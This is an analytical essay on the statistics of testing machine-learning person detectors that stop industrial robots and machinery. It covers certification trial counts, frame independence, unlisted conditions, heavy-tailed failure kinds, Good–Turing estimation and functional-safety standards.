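A real test for person detectors shows how far ordinary practice is from these numbers. DGUV Test is the certification network of Germany's statutory accident insurance. Its *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (GS-BAU-71, 2026) applies to camera systems that warn the driver of an excavator or similar machine when somebody is nearby. A product has to pass this test before the insurer for the building trade will include it in its safety awards.

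In the main part, a test person between 1.50 and 1.90 metres tall stands in at least 20 positions around a stationary machine, including three at the minimum distance and three at the maximum. The person wears everyday clothes, once with a high-visibility vest and helmet and once without. At the three nearest positions, the person stands upright, seen from the front, side and back. At the others, the tester picks two of six stances at random (standing or kneeling, each seen from the front, side or back). Before each trial, the tester covers the sensor and then uncovers it.

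In a second part, the person stands upright in at least ten positions, with a pillar, board or similar object hiding about a third of their body. The tester also places a cylinder roughly the size of a crouching person in ten positions, with and without a high-visibility vest, and the system must never report it as a person.

The system has to detect the person and give a warning in every trial, but there are few trials. The wording does not specify the exact number. If each of the 20 positions needs one trial with the vest and one without, the unconcealed part has 40 trials. If the person also has to repeat every stance in both outfits, the three nearest positions have 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 trials and the other 17 have 17 × 2 × 2 = 68, for a total of 86. The German text of the previous edition, DGUV Test's *Grundsätze für die Prüfung von Personenerkennungssystemen für Erdbaumaschinen* (2023), seems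 to support the larger number, because it calls for three orientations "jeweils" (in each case).

The 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate is 7.2% after 40 trials without a miss and 3.4% after 86. The table gives the chance that detectors of different quality would pass.

| True miss rate per trial | Chance of passing 40 trials | Chance of passing 86 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.01% |
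| 5% | 13% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 67% | 42% |
| 0.1% | 96% | 92% |

A detector that misses one person in 100 has a fair chance of passing the test. If it controlled the robot arm and people entered the arm's area ten times an hour, it would miss someone about once every ten hours.

Even the bounds of 7.2% and 3.4% are too low, because they assume that the trials are independent and drawn at random from real use. In the test, the tester chooses the positions and the machine doesn't move. The rules exclude heavy rain, dust, fog, smoke, and light levels below 50 or above 80,000 lux. (The 2023 edition excluded all rain.) Testers check artificial light, other vest colours and different camera heights only by sampling, with no stated number of trials. The rules require only one test person. If a detector always missed one person in 50 because of their build or skin tone, a test with one person would fail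 to reveal this 98% of the time, however many positions that person stood in.

GS-BAU-71 leaves out pairs of attributes that a pairwise array would cover. The person never kneels at the minimum distance or behind an obstacle. The first omission is especially unfortunate because a worker kneeling right next to an excavator is hard for the driver to see. The test also doesn't require anyone to lie down or bend over.

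The test is still useful for its purpose. It will almost certainly reject a detector that misses one person in five, or one that reacts to the vest instead of the wearer. Buyers also learn that the product can cover a minimum area and warn without noticeable delay. DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing and certification of safety-related assistance systems* (2026) assumes that a system that only warns about people has a supporting effect, leaves full responsibility with the user, and doesn't require the system to meet a performance level. For a driver who is supposed to look around anyway, a warning that works 97% of the time is an improvement. The certificate would be very weak evidence that a detector can be relied on to stop a robot arm by itself.

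### Nine frames multiplied together

Kurzidem and colleagues calculate their figure of four in a million without a large number of trials, by raising the frame miss rate on their deliberately difficult test set (0.2518) to the ninth power.

The arithmetic is correct. Eight frames would give 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ and nine give 4.1 × 10⁻⁶, so nine is the smallest number that gets below their limit of 10⁻⁵. The margin is thin, since a frame miss rate of 27.8% would raise the nine-frame result to the limit. But the rate in an ordinary shift should be lower than on a set full of hidden and covered people. The figure is also for the learned model alone, without the conventional motion detector the team added as a fallback.

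The result depends on frames being independent, which Kurzidem and colleagues equate with having no systematic errors. But they show two such errors: a person bending down to tie a shoe and a person mostly hidden behind a box. They later add unusual clothing, such as fire-protection suits. By their own account, the condition doesn't hold for this detector. They reasonably present the result as one step in a development process that still has to deal with these weaknesses, but four in a million is not a bound on how often the arm would fail to stop.

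It doesn't take an invisible worker to spoil the calculation. Suppose half of all entries are easy, with a frame miss rate of 10%, and the other half are harder, with a rate of 40.4%. The average is still 25.2%. But a run of nine misses now has a probability of

½ × 0.10⁹ + ½ × 0.404⁹ = 1.4 × 10⁻⁴,

which is 35 times the Fraunhofer figure, even though the frames within each entry are independent. Nearly all of it comes from the harder half. Whenever some workers are harder to see than others, multiplying the average gives too low an answer.

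Suppose that for one person in 1,000 the detector fails in every frame, perhaps because of what they are wearing, and that for everyone else its misses are independent from frame to frame. The average frame miss rate is again 25.2%.

| Frames | Probability of missing all of them, if all frames are independent | The same, if the detector never sees 1 person in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.2% | 25.2% |
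| 5 | 1 in 990 | 1 in 500 |
| 9 | 1 in 245,000 | 1 in 996 |
| 20 | 1 in 950 billion | 1 in 1,000 |

Testing more frames cannot bring the second figure below one in 1,000. At ten entries an hour, that means one dangerous miss every 100 hours, a rate 1,000 times the limit for level b. The team could not have noticed this from the frame miss rate, because people the detector always misses would account for only about eight of the 7,532 people labelled in the test images.

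Butler and Finelli describe the same mistake about backup software. Suppose three teams each write a version of a program, each version fails on one input in a million, and the system follows the majority. If failures are independent, two versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, the system's chance of failing in a given hour is about one in 100 million. If failures aren't independent, that chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program were run on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

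Littlewood and Strigini explain why. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the input is probably hard, and the next version is more likely to fail too. Likewise, a miss in the first frame is evidence that this worker is hard to see. Adding cameras helps only if they fail in different cases. A second angle may solve the problem of the box, but a fire-protection suit looks unusual from every side.

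The hourly failure rate depends on what the arm does after it stops, because that determines how many nine-frame sequences to count. If the arm stays still until somebody resets it, only the first sequence of each entry matters, as in the earlier conversion for ten entries an hour. If it restarts whenever the detector finds no one in the area, every later sequence is another chance to fail. At 25 images a second, an hour with a worker constantly present contains 10,000 separate sequences. Even if misses in different frames are independent, the arm would then wrongly restart about once every 25 hours of presence, which is roughly 4,000 times the limit for level b.

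The direct way to measure the probability of nine straight misses is to record many entries and count how often they occur. Showing that they occur in fewer than one entry in 100,000 takes 300,000 entries with no such run. Multiplying the per-frame miss probabilities avoids recording those entries, but it assumes the result instead of measuring it.

### Entries can depend on each other too

Counting entries instead of frames removes most of the problem, but the same workers come back every day, usually in the same clothes and under the same lamps. Suppose the team records 50 workers, each walking in 600 times, and the detector never misses one. The formula gives a bound of 0.01% for 30,000 entries. But if the detector's failures depend on who the worker is, the team has tested only 50 cases, and up to 5.8% of workers could be people it never detects. This matters a great deal if the company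 wants to sell the detector, but less if those 50 workers are the only people who will ever enter the hall.

Salako and Muhammad (2026) study an assessor who isn't sure that trials are independent. Their model allows each result to depend on the one before. They calculate how low the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is at most 1% could be, given the assessor's stated beliefs. This minimum rises with each failure-free trial at first, but after a long enough run without failures it begins to fall and eventually goes to zero.

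An unreliable detector can run for a very long time without a miss if the conditions stay easy. A month without a miss in the hall may mean that the detector is good, or that nobody knelt and the loading door stayed shut. In the worst case, the second explanation fits better as the run gets longer, though an actual assessor needn't lose confidence. The assessor can rule out the second explanation by checking how much the conditions varied, for example by counting the different workers, outfits and weather conditions in the recordings.

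### What a covering array says about the average

A covering array is even further from a representative sample. Its rows are chosen to include every pair of values, so a fire-protection suit appears about as often as grey overalls. Putting n = 30 into the formula gives an upper bound of 9.5% on the miss rate, but at best this would apply to a hall where workers wore each outfit and adopted each pose about equally often.

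To estimate the miss rate in a real hall from the array results, the team needs the hall's exposure profile. Suppose the detector dangerously misses 1 in 100 kneeling workers and 1 in 100,000 other workers. In a hall where workers kneel in 1% of entries, it misses about one entry in 9,000. In a hall where they do floor-level assembly and kneel in half of all entries, it misses about one in 200, a rate about 45 times higher with the same detector and the same test results.

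Knowing the profile isn't enough, because a 30-row array leaves nearly all of the robot area's cells untested. If the tested cells account for 1% of entries, even perfect performance in them leaves the miss rate for the other 99% unknown. The team can estimate that rate only by assuming that untested cells behave like tested ones, which seemed doubtful for learned detectors.

A good average has the opposite weakness. Kurzidem and colleagues warn that a model can have high overall accuracy and still make systematic errors. Suppose one entry in a million is by a technician in a fire-protection suit, and the detector never recognises the suit. If it detects everyone else, its miss rate is one in a million, which just about meets the limit for level b. A representative sample of 300,000 entries has a 74% chance of not including the technician. If it doesn't, the test supports a correct claim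 that the miss rate is below one in 100,000, yet the arm will fail to stop every time the technician walks in. Testing the detector on someone wearing the suit would reveal the failure in ten minutes.

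## What do factors nobody listed do to the bound?

A bound on the miss rate holds only for the conditions that occurred during the test. If some property of the scene stayed the same throughout, a clean result doesn't rule out the detector missing everybody once that property changes. Testers can reduce this problem by varying their scenes at random. This helps even with properties they haven't thought of, but only those that come up fairly often.

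### One floor, one camera, one set of overalls

Each cell contains many different scenes. Two workers may both kneel in grey overalls in dim light, half hidden behind a crate, one on dry concrete and the other on a floor that a cleaning machine has just left wet. The robot area's list has no attribute for a wet floor, so both scenes can belong to the same cell. The miss rate in that cell is an average over everything the list leaves out:

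miss rate in a cell = w × p₀ + (1 − w) × p₁

Here p₀ is the miss rate under the unlisted conditions of the test site, p₁ is the average miss rate under all other unlisted conditions, and w is the share of real entries in the cell that match the test site.

Suppose the team stages 3,000 entries in this cell on a dry floor and the detector misses none. The zero-failure bound for p₀ is then 0.1%. In the production hall, the floor is wet in 5% of entries, and the worker's reflection makes the detector dangerously miss half of those entries. The real miss rate is at least 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5%, or 25 times the bound. Staging 3 million entries on the dry floor would lower the bound to one in a million, but the real miss rate would still be at least 2.5%.

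The test limits p₀ but not p₁, which could be as high as 1. If the team knows that 95% of real entries match the test site, it can claim only that the miss rate is below 0.95 × 0.1% + 5%, or about 5.1%. If it doesn't know that share, it can't claim any limit below 100%. To reach the level d allowance this way, it would have to know that fewer than one entry in ten million happens when the hall differs from the test site in a way that matters to the detector.

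Things are better if the condition occurs in the test but too rarely. Let r be the largest ratio between any condition's share of real entries and its share of test entries. Then

real miss rate ≤ r × miss rate under test conditions

If the floor is wet in 1% of test entries and 5% of real ones, r is 5, and a bound of 0.1% becomes 0.5%. If the floor is never wet in the test, r is infinite and there is no bound.

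A single test site keeps many such conditions constant. *Person Detection and Tracking from an Overhead Crane LiDAR* (2026) evaluates detectors on lidar data (distances measured with laser light) recorded and labelled in one crane workspace. It reports results by distance, so readers can see how far away detection still works. But data from one workspace can't show how well the same detectors would work over a different floor or among other machinery.

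Engineers can also make the place of use resemble the test site. *Enhancing Computer Vision Model Generalization in Warehouse Facilities* (2026) does this for a system that looks for anomalies in warehouse lifting equipment. Its developers choose camera positions and the moment of each photograph so that images from a new warehouse look like the training images. This raises w, but only for the properties the developers know to keep the same. It is easier with equipment than with people, who dress and move as they like.

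### What can be missing from a list

A list of attributes can have three kinds of gap:

| Gap | Example in the robot hall | Does a higher t help? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing attribute | A wet floor, if no attribute describes the floor's condition | No |
| Missing value of a listed attribute | A yellow raincoat, if clothing has only the five listed values | No |
| Untested combination of listed values | Kneeling in grey overalls in glare, if the array covers only pairs | Yes, t = 3 is enough |

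Raising t can at most lead to testing all 51,840 cells, none of which includes a person in a yellow raincoat. The covering array's guarantee was never meant to extend beyond those cells. Gladisch and colleagues ask that a test set contain "all known, relevant effects", which leaves out unknown ones.

In the 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman, an engineer with about 30 years in self-driving car safety, describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. The system had apparently not been trained in rain or around construction zones, where people often wear that colour. Koopman suggests that a system trained only in fair weather might learn to treat anything yellow as a road sign.

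Whether this counts as a missing attribute or a missing value depends on the testers' list. If they had listed only pose, lighting and occlusion, clothing would be a missing attribute. If they had listed clothing as dark or light, yellow would be a missing value. The list for the robot area includes a high-visibility vest, which would appear in about six rows of a 30-row array. The tests would therefore probably expose a detector that can't recognise people in yellow vests.

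People may also leave out a value because it seems harmless. Spivey (2024) describes a study in which three 2023 cars with automatic emergency braking each approached a crossing mannequin at 40 km/h under three levels of street lighting. The mannequin wore black, black with a reflective jacket, white, or black with reflective strips arranged to show the movement of the limbs. Such strips help human drivers recognise a person. But according to Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, the Honda and Mazda systems struggled with them, and nobody knows exactly why. David Kidd, who worked on the study at the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, thinks the moving strips "probably confounded their sensors". The Subaru failed to stop in time in only one trial, and the mannequin was wearing the strips in that trial too.

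The American motoring organisation AAA found a similar spread in its 2025 tests, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*. At night, high-visibility clothing improved avoidance in some cases and caused a complete loss of detection in others. A tester who listed "high-visibility vest" as one value and used a plain vest in every scene could miss this problem.

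Detectors can also miss people in scenes that look ordinary. Koopman's slides for a NASA workshop, *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), show detectors missing a person next to a light pole and a person in front of a dark vehicle. These look like untested combinations, which a higher t should catch only if the list has a value for each part. The robot area's list doesn't mention posts, so even an array with t = 8 might never place a worker beside one.

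A factor missing from the testers' list may do no harm, but the team can't assume that without testing it. *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles* (Madala and Do, 2021) distinguishes what is unknown to the engineers from what is unknown to the vehicle or to the learned model. A model may handle an object that no engineer has thought of, because it generalises from its training. It may also fail on a type of clothing that every engineer knows but nobody put in the training data.

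### A hundred kinds of surprise, or a hundred thousand

One natural response is to run the detector for a long time, fixing each failure until no more appear. Koopman's 2018 slides show that how well this works depends on how many kinds of failure there are.

Suppose a self-driving car meets one unsafe surprise per million miles, and its developers test it for a billion miles. They will see about 1,000 surprises. Koopman compares two ways in which these could arise:

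| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of one particular kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen in a billion miles | All, about ten times each | About 1%, nearly all of them once |
| Distance between surprises after fixing every kind seen | No surprises left, with luck | 1.01 million miles |

With 100 kinds of surprise, the chance that any of them stays hidden for the whole billion miles is less than half a percent. But if there are 100,000 kinds, the developers make about 1,000 repairs and the car is only 1% safer. Longer testing helps very slowly, and they would need about 230 billion miles to find enough kinds to cut the rate of surprises by 90%.

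The same arithmetic applies to the robot hall. Suppose oddities cause one dangerous miss in 10,000 entries, and the team observes a million entries and fixes the roughly 100 failures it sees. If there are ten kinds of oddity, the team will almost certainly have found them all. If there are 10,000 equally common kinds, it will have found about 1%, and the detector will still dangerously miss about one entry in 10,100, a rate almost 1,000 times the limit for level d.

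This is the heavy-tail ceiling. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, a short 2018 post, concludes that it could prevent developers from reaching acceptable safety just by driving the vehicle and fixing the failures they find. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) adds that developers may be unable to afford to find enough of the unknown hazards, even when all the evidence about known hazards suggests the vehicle is safe.

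The calculation assumes that each repair fixes only the kind of failure that prompted it, which seems too pessimistic for a learned detector. Training the detector on a worker carrying polished steel may also help it with mirrors and panes of glass. If each of the 1,000 repairs in Koopman's second case also fixed 99 other kinds, with no overlap, no kinds of failure would remain. According to the 2018 post itself, developers can be expected to make some progress by generalising from observed data to whole classes of unusual situation.

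But repairs can also do less than the calculation assumes. In the 2026 essay, Koopman points to a school district that tried without success to help the robotaxi company Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. A team can measure how far a repair generalises by training on some kinds of oddity and testing on others held back from training.

### How long is the tail indoors?

Koopman's two cases show what could happen, but not which one applies to a particular place. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many kinds of failure occur in indoor workplaces and how often each recurs, which would settle the question there.

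The tail is probably shorter in a production hall than on the road. A hall has no snow, cyclists or Halloween costumes. Mostly the same trained people come in every day, and the company can decide what they wear and where they walk.

*Action Recognition based Industrial Safety Violation Detection* (2024) finds that existing video datasets are usually well curated and don't fully capture how dynamic and chaotic industrial environments are. *DICL-Qwen3VL* (2026), on recognising workwear, lists poor lighting, occlusion, clutter and changing styles of workwear among the conditions on indoor sites. Neither paper counts rare conditions, so they are only weak evidence of a long tail, but they are better evidence that a detector's score on a clean dataset will overstate how well it does in a hall.

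A tail that is short by ordinary standards may still be too long for the robot arm. A single kind of oddity that occurs once a year and always makes the detector fail causes 114 times as many dangerous misses as level d allows. The team would need to find every oddity of this sort, including those its current staff have never seen.

The tail also gets longer if the company sells the detector. It might be short in the first hall but long across a thousand customers, because a factor could be common in one hall and absent from all the others. One hall might have a mirror-finish tank, another a window that faces the evening sun, and a third a tradition of fancy dress on the last day before the holidays.

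### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

A record of past observations contains some information about what it lacks. If a team keeps coming across things it has seen only once, it should expect more new ones. Good–Turing estimation turns this into a number:

estimated probability that the next observation is of a new kind = number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of observations

Suppose somebody in the robot hall logs what each worker is carrying. After 10,000 entries, the log contains thousands of boxes, hundreds of ladders, and 12 objects that appear only once, such as a sheet of polished steel and an inflatable crane. The estimated chance that the next entry will be an object not yet in the log is 12/10,000, or about one in 830.

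To see why this works, we can treat each of the 10,000 log entries in turn as the next to arrive. Its object would be new if none of the other 9,999 entries contained it, which is true of exactly 12 of the 10,000.

Alan Turing developed the method during the Second World War while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher. McAllester and Schapire write in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* (2000) that Enigma operators chose three-letter sequences from a book and tended to reuse those at the top of a page where the binding was creased. Turing wanted to know how likely the next sequence was to be one that had already occurred. I. J. Good, who worked with Turing, published the analysis in 1953.

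The method can distinguish Koopman's two cases. With 100 kinds of surprise, hardly any would occur exactly once in a billion miles, so the estimated rate of new ones is close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 would occur exactly once, which gives a correct estimate of 0.99 new surprises per million miles. A team that sees mostly repeats among its failures therefore has some reason to keep fixing them. If nearly every failure is new, the team should doubt that its repairs will ever be enough.

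### Why one in a million is out of reach

The estimate is right on average, but any particular log could be misleading. A safety argument needs an upper bound, and McAllester and Schapire prove one that holds whatever the true frequencies are. With probability at least 1 − δ, for m independent observations,

unseen probability ≤ Good–Turing estimate + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/δ) ÷ m)

At 95% confidence δ is 0.05, and the margin added to the estimate comes to about 9.2/√m.

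| Entries in the log | Margin added to the estimate | Time at ten entries an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2% | 6 weeks |
| 1 million | 0.92% | 11 years |
| 100 million | 0.092% | 1,140 years |
| 85 trillion | 1 in a million | Nearly a billion years |

For the log of carried objects, the estimate is 0.12% and the upper bound is 9.3%, so almost all of the bound is margin. To make the margin ten times smaller, the team needs a hundred times as many entries. The bound would include the whole margin even if no object in the log occurred only once.

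Part of this comes from the proof rather than any real difficulty. Mourtada (2025), in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*, proves a bound whose margin shrinks in proportion to 1/m, so ten times as many entries make it ten times smaller. With the constants in that proof, reducing the margin to one in a million would still take about 21 billion entries, or around 240,000 years in the hall. The bound also has a second term that grows with the length of the tail, which the team doesn't know.

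Better proofs could bring these numbers down, but only to a point. Suppose a group of rare conditions together occur in one entry in a million. As with the zero-failure bound, it takes about 3 million entries to be 95% sure of seeing at least one of them. (Mourtada gives half this number as a minimum because the proof uses a rougher inequality.) With a long tail the minimum is higher, since each condition needs its own chance to appear.

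Even a perfect version of Good–Turing estimation would therefore need at least as much data to show that a detector meets the level d allowance as directly counting dangerous misses would. It may well be a good way to decide whether to keep looking for new conditions.

Mossel and Ohannessian (2019), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, prove that no method can estimate the unseen probability to within a small percentage of its true value for every possible set of frequencies. In one of their examples, two halls each have a log of 10,000 entries. Something unusual happens in one entry in 100 million in the first hall and one in 10 billion in the second. Both logs will almost certainly contain only ordinary entries, so any method has to return the same answer for both. Since the true values differ by a factor of 100, that answer is wrong by a factor of at least ten for one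 of the halls.

They also cite earlier proofs that Good–Turing estimation achieves this accuracy, given enough data, when the tail is heavy. It fails for some distributions with light tails, in which the remaining probability drops quickly. So the method is most accurate in halls with heavy tails, which are also the worst for the team because the remaining probability drops slowly. To do better in a hall with a light tail, the team has to assume something about the tail's shape, and the result then depends on that assumption.

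### Counting only what somebody can name

All of these bounds assume that somebody can tell whether two observations are of the same kind. In the Enigma case this was easy, because two three-letter sequences are either identical or not. For scenes in a production hall, the judgment depends on what the person keeping the log notices and how finely they categorize it.

If they write "other object" for everything except boxes and ladders, no kind will occur exactly once, and the estimate will be zero. If they describe every entry down to the folds in the worker's sleeves, all 10,000 entries will be unique, and the estimate will be 100%. Each estimate is correct for its own way of dividing the entries into kinds. The useful division is based on the differences that affect the detector's performance, and nobody knows in advance which those are.

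Some factors may never get into the log. If the company changes the floor polish and the detector starts to miss kneeling workers against the shine, somebody who records carried objects will see nothing new. Flicker from an ageing lamp could go unnoticed in the same way. The log might show fewer new objects each month while the danger to workers grows.

A team can search for such factors by starting with scenes where the detector does unexpectedly badly. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) does this for a car's lidar. Experts first list the conditions they think cause misses, such as occlusion and reflection. The team uses recorded data to estimate how likely a miss is under each combination of these conditions. A statistical test then picks out scenes whose results don't fit the estimates, and the experts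 look through these for a cause they left out (the paper's example is traffic density). The team adds the new condition to the model and checks whether fewer scenes now fail to fit.

This is a sensible way to extend a list. But the experts won't always recognise anything new in a surprising scene, and Adee and colleagues then treat the scene as an acceptable random occurrence. Some of these scenes will be random and others may involve a real factor that nobody has named, but the procedure gives the team no way to tell which. Staging the same scene repeatedly, as suggested earlier for the robot hall, would help.

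The Good–Turing figure estimates how often new kinds of object will appear, not how often the detector will miss them. The detector may handle most new objects, in which case the figure overstates the danger from them. The figure can also understate the danger, because a kind that occurred once and passed once counts as seen, although a single pass is almost no evidence about it. The estimate also comes out too low when log entries aren't independent. For example, if one worker carries the same sheet of steel back and forth all week, it might appear in the log 40 times and no longer count as a rarity.

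### What random variation covers

A varied set of tests will include many unlisted factors by accident, which gives the coverage argument a reasonable defence against them. Gladisch and colleagues tested this with their model of roads and lanes. After they already had their 420 pairwise tests, they added road friction as a factor, with four values from very low to high.

Until then, every test had implicitly assumed normal friction. When they kept the 420 tests and used the generator to complete the set, it added 63. (This is three times 21, as one would expect if each of the three missing friction levels had to occur with 21 values of some other attribute.) They then gave each of the 420 tests a random friction level, as if friction had varied all along without anyone recording it. They did this ten times. Nine times the generator added no tests, and once it added a single test to cover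 the one missing pair out of 7,088.

If a factor varies freely during collection, the tests may cover its pairs with other factors before anyone has thought of it. Varied scenes have this advantage over a fixed test site, and they take little extra work, because a crew that has to stage 30 scenes anyway can use different people, spots in the hall and times of day.

However, the experiment suited random variation because it had 420 tests and a factor with four equally likely values. In the robot area, a 30-row array includes each pose only about five times. If the hall had four equally common types of floor and the crew picked one at random for each row, about 17 of the 128 pairs of a floor type and a listed value would still be missing.

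Rare values are a bigger problem. The table gives the chance that a set of independent, randomly varied scenes includes an unlisted condition.

| Share of scenes with the condition | 30 scenes | 420 scenes | 3,000 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 96% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 26% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 34% | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.03% | 0.4% | 3% |

A condition that affects one entry in 100,000 and always makes the detector fail would put the arm at 100 times the limit for level d. A set of 3,000 varied scenes would almost certainly not include that condition.

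The table also holds only if the condition varies independently from one scene to the next. Gladisch and colleagues ensured this by having a program assign the friction. On a real road, friction depends largely on the weather and changes little for hours. If a crew recorded the 420 tests over ten days and each day had one of four equally likely levels of friction, there would be a 22% chance that at least one level never occurred. Many factors in a hall also change slowly, including the cleaning schedule and the position of the sun.

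Some factors, such as the floor material, the ceiling height and the model of camera, vary only between halls. If the detector's failures depend on one of these, a year without a dangerous miss in 342 halls gives the team only 342 independent trials, rather than the 30 million entries that seemed to support the level d claim earlier. The team can then say with 95% confidence only that the detector is blind in fewer than about 0.9% of halls, and the next customer's hall could be one of them.

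Simulation doesn't remove the difficulty. Koopman points out in his 2018 slides that simulations and closed test courses both check only what somebody has thought of. In a simulated hall, the floor is never wet unless a programmer has made it wet. A closed course is slightly better, because real weather and real people add some unplanned variation.

Finally, a random sample of last year's entries can't include conditions that first appear next year. The company may switch to a new supplier of overalls, repaint the machines or start a night shift. If it buys reflective overalls in January, a bound from last year's recordings no longer covers most of the people who walk in. Adee and colleagues warn that new phenomena can also emerge on the road, even if the original list of conditions was complete.

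## Do standards and certifiers ask for coverage, a failure rate or both?

Most of the relevant standards and guidelines ask for both coverage and a failure rate, but few specify how much coverage or what rate. The machinery standard for sensors that protect people comes closest to setting a miss rate, and European aviation guidance comes closest to requiring complete coverage. Neither gives the team with the robot arm a full procedure. Engineers still disagree about what kind of failure it is when a learned detector misses a person, and their answer affects which evidence they ask for.

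### Worn-out relays and design mistakes

The functional safety standards ISO 13849 and IEC 61508 distinguish between random hardware failures and systematic failures. A random hardware failure happens when a part breaks at an unpredictable time, for example when a relay's contacts weld together. Manufacturers can test thousands of identical relays and work out how many will fail per hour. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification or design, so every copy fails whenever the triggering condition occurs, until somebody changes the design. The standards set hourly limits for random failures. They control systematic failures mainly by prescribing methods such as reviews, testing and documentation, with stricter methods at higher safety levels.

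A detector that never learned to recognise crouching workers fits the second description. Supporters of coverage therefore object to asking for a miss rate, because the useful response is to find the weakness and remove it. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, add that nobody can test a detector on enough data to measure its false negative rate across all real situations. They recommend looking for images that make it fail, so a good addition to the test set lowers the measured score. Gladisch and colleagues at Bosch also care about each individual test, so a good average over other scenes doesn't make up for missing a worker kneeling in glare.

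One reason to ask for a failure rate is that learned detectors make mistakes even in the conditions they were built for. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Braband, of the train manufacturer Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, point out that many machine learning models are statistical models. They conclude that part of the budget for dangerous random failures has to go to the model's own errors. If the electronics used 40% of the robot arm's level d budget and there were ten entries an hour, the detector could dangerously miss only one entry in about 17 million.

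A risk assessment also needs a probability. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, study driverless freight trains. They conclude from the available performance data that a single learned channel can't meet the hazard rate required for SIL 3, the level above the robot arm's. They propose two independent channels, with the train treating the track as blocked if either reports an obstacle. They could not have determined from a list of passed combinations whether one channel was enough.

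### How each side answers the other

Supporters of coverage can reply that the standards have never required a failure rate for ordinary software. Developers who follow IEC 61508 show that they used the prescribed methods, and assessors accept this. On this view, a detector shouldn't need a failure rate if the program that controls the motor doesn't.

The methods that standards prescribe don't carry over well to neural networks. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) finds problems with each of the main activities in conventional software development. Engineers can't fully review a network's internal logic or trace a wrong output to its cause, and they have to revalidate the whole system after any retraining. Combination testing might make up for some of these problems, but researchers haven't established the interaction rule for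 networks.

Supporters of failure rates have to explain how such low rates could be measured. One option is to require less of the detector. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes a system that recognises a particular type of airport sign while an aircraft is taxiing. Its developers use a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into an accident, to calculate that the detector may miss at most one sign in 5,000 taxi operations. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence takes about 15,000 operations without a miss, which is feasible. If other safeguards in the robot hall allowed the same limit for its detector, the team could collect enough entries in about nine weeks.

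But the other safeguards must work when the detector fails. If two channels each miss one entry in 10,000 and share 1% of their misses, both fail together in one entry in a million, which is 100 times as often as if their misses were independent. Gleirscher and colleagues suggest that the second channel could be a differently trained network. This seems risky for a person detector, since both networks' training data may include few crouching workers. Finding the cases where both fail again requires systematic search.

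Part of the dispute is about whether a learned detector has a failure rate at all. In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ganesh (2023) reports that experts are as divided on this as they were about conventional software. According to Ganesh, the aviation regulator EASA accepts failure rates for learned models in its guidance, which seems to contradict its position that software doesn't have them.

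A detector can have a failure rate even if all its failures are systematic. A typical trained detector gives the same answer every time it receives the same image. But workers kneel, change clothes and walk past the loading door at unpredictable times, so the misses also come at unpredictable times. If the detector never recognises a fire-protection suit and somebody wears one in the hall about once a year, it has a rate of about one dangerous miss a year. The rate would be different in another hall, just as relays wear out faster under heavier loads, though engineers know much more about how load affects a relay than about how clothing affects a detector.

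The distinction between random and systematic failures therefore doesn't determine which evidence to collect. It does affect the remedy, since the team can't eliminate wear but can retrain a detector on fire-protection suits. Schäbe seems comfortable with both approaches. *Systematic Failures and Proability* (Schäbe, 2025) calls hazard analysis a main instrument against systematic failures, five years after Schäbe argued for a share of the random-failure budget.

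### A miss rate in the sensor standard

IEC 62998-1, on sensors that protect people from machinery, fits the robot arm best. Unlike the laser scanner standard, its 2026 draft covers devices that must tell one kind of object from another, so it applies to a camera that stops the arm for workers and ignores carts.

The current version is a technical specification from 2019, which sorts sensors into six performance classes. Each class has a minimum probability that the sensor's output is safe. Morikawa and Matsubara reproduce these values and the formula behind them:

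P > 1 − L/D

Here P is the required probability, L is the limit on dangerous failures per hour, and D is the number of times per hour the machine relies on the sensor. The same conversion gave the robot arm its limit of one entry in ten million.

The third column below is an inference. It shows hourly limits and demand rates that reproduce the published figures.

| Performance class | Highest permitted probability of a dangerous output | Limit and demand rate that give this figure |
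|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 417 | 10⁻⁴ per hour, one demand a day |
| B | 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁵ per hour, one demand an hour |
| C | 1 in 333,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, one demand an hour |
| D | 1 in 4 million | 10⁻⁶ per hour, four demands an hour |
| E | 1 in 40 million | 10⁻⁷ per hour, four demands an hour |
| F | 1 in 400 million | 10⁻⁸ per hour, four demands an hour |

If this reading is right, a sensor that barely met class D would be good enough for level d with an entry every fifteen minutes, but not with ten entries an hour.

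The official number is as hard to reach as the earlier calculations suggested. Demonstrating one in 4 million by counting would take 12 million trials without a failure. For sensors that measure something, engineers can take a shortcut. Morikawa and Matsubara give the example of a learned component that estimates distance, with errors that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). A few hundred measurements are enough to estimate the width of the curve, and its formula then gives the probability of a very large error. Under Class E, only errors beyond about 5.6 standard deviations may be dangerous.

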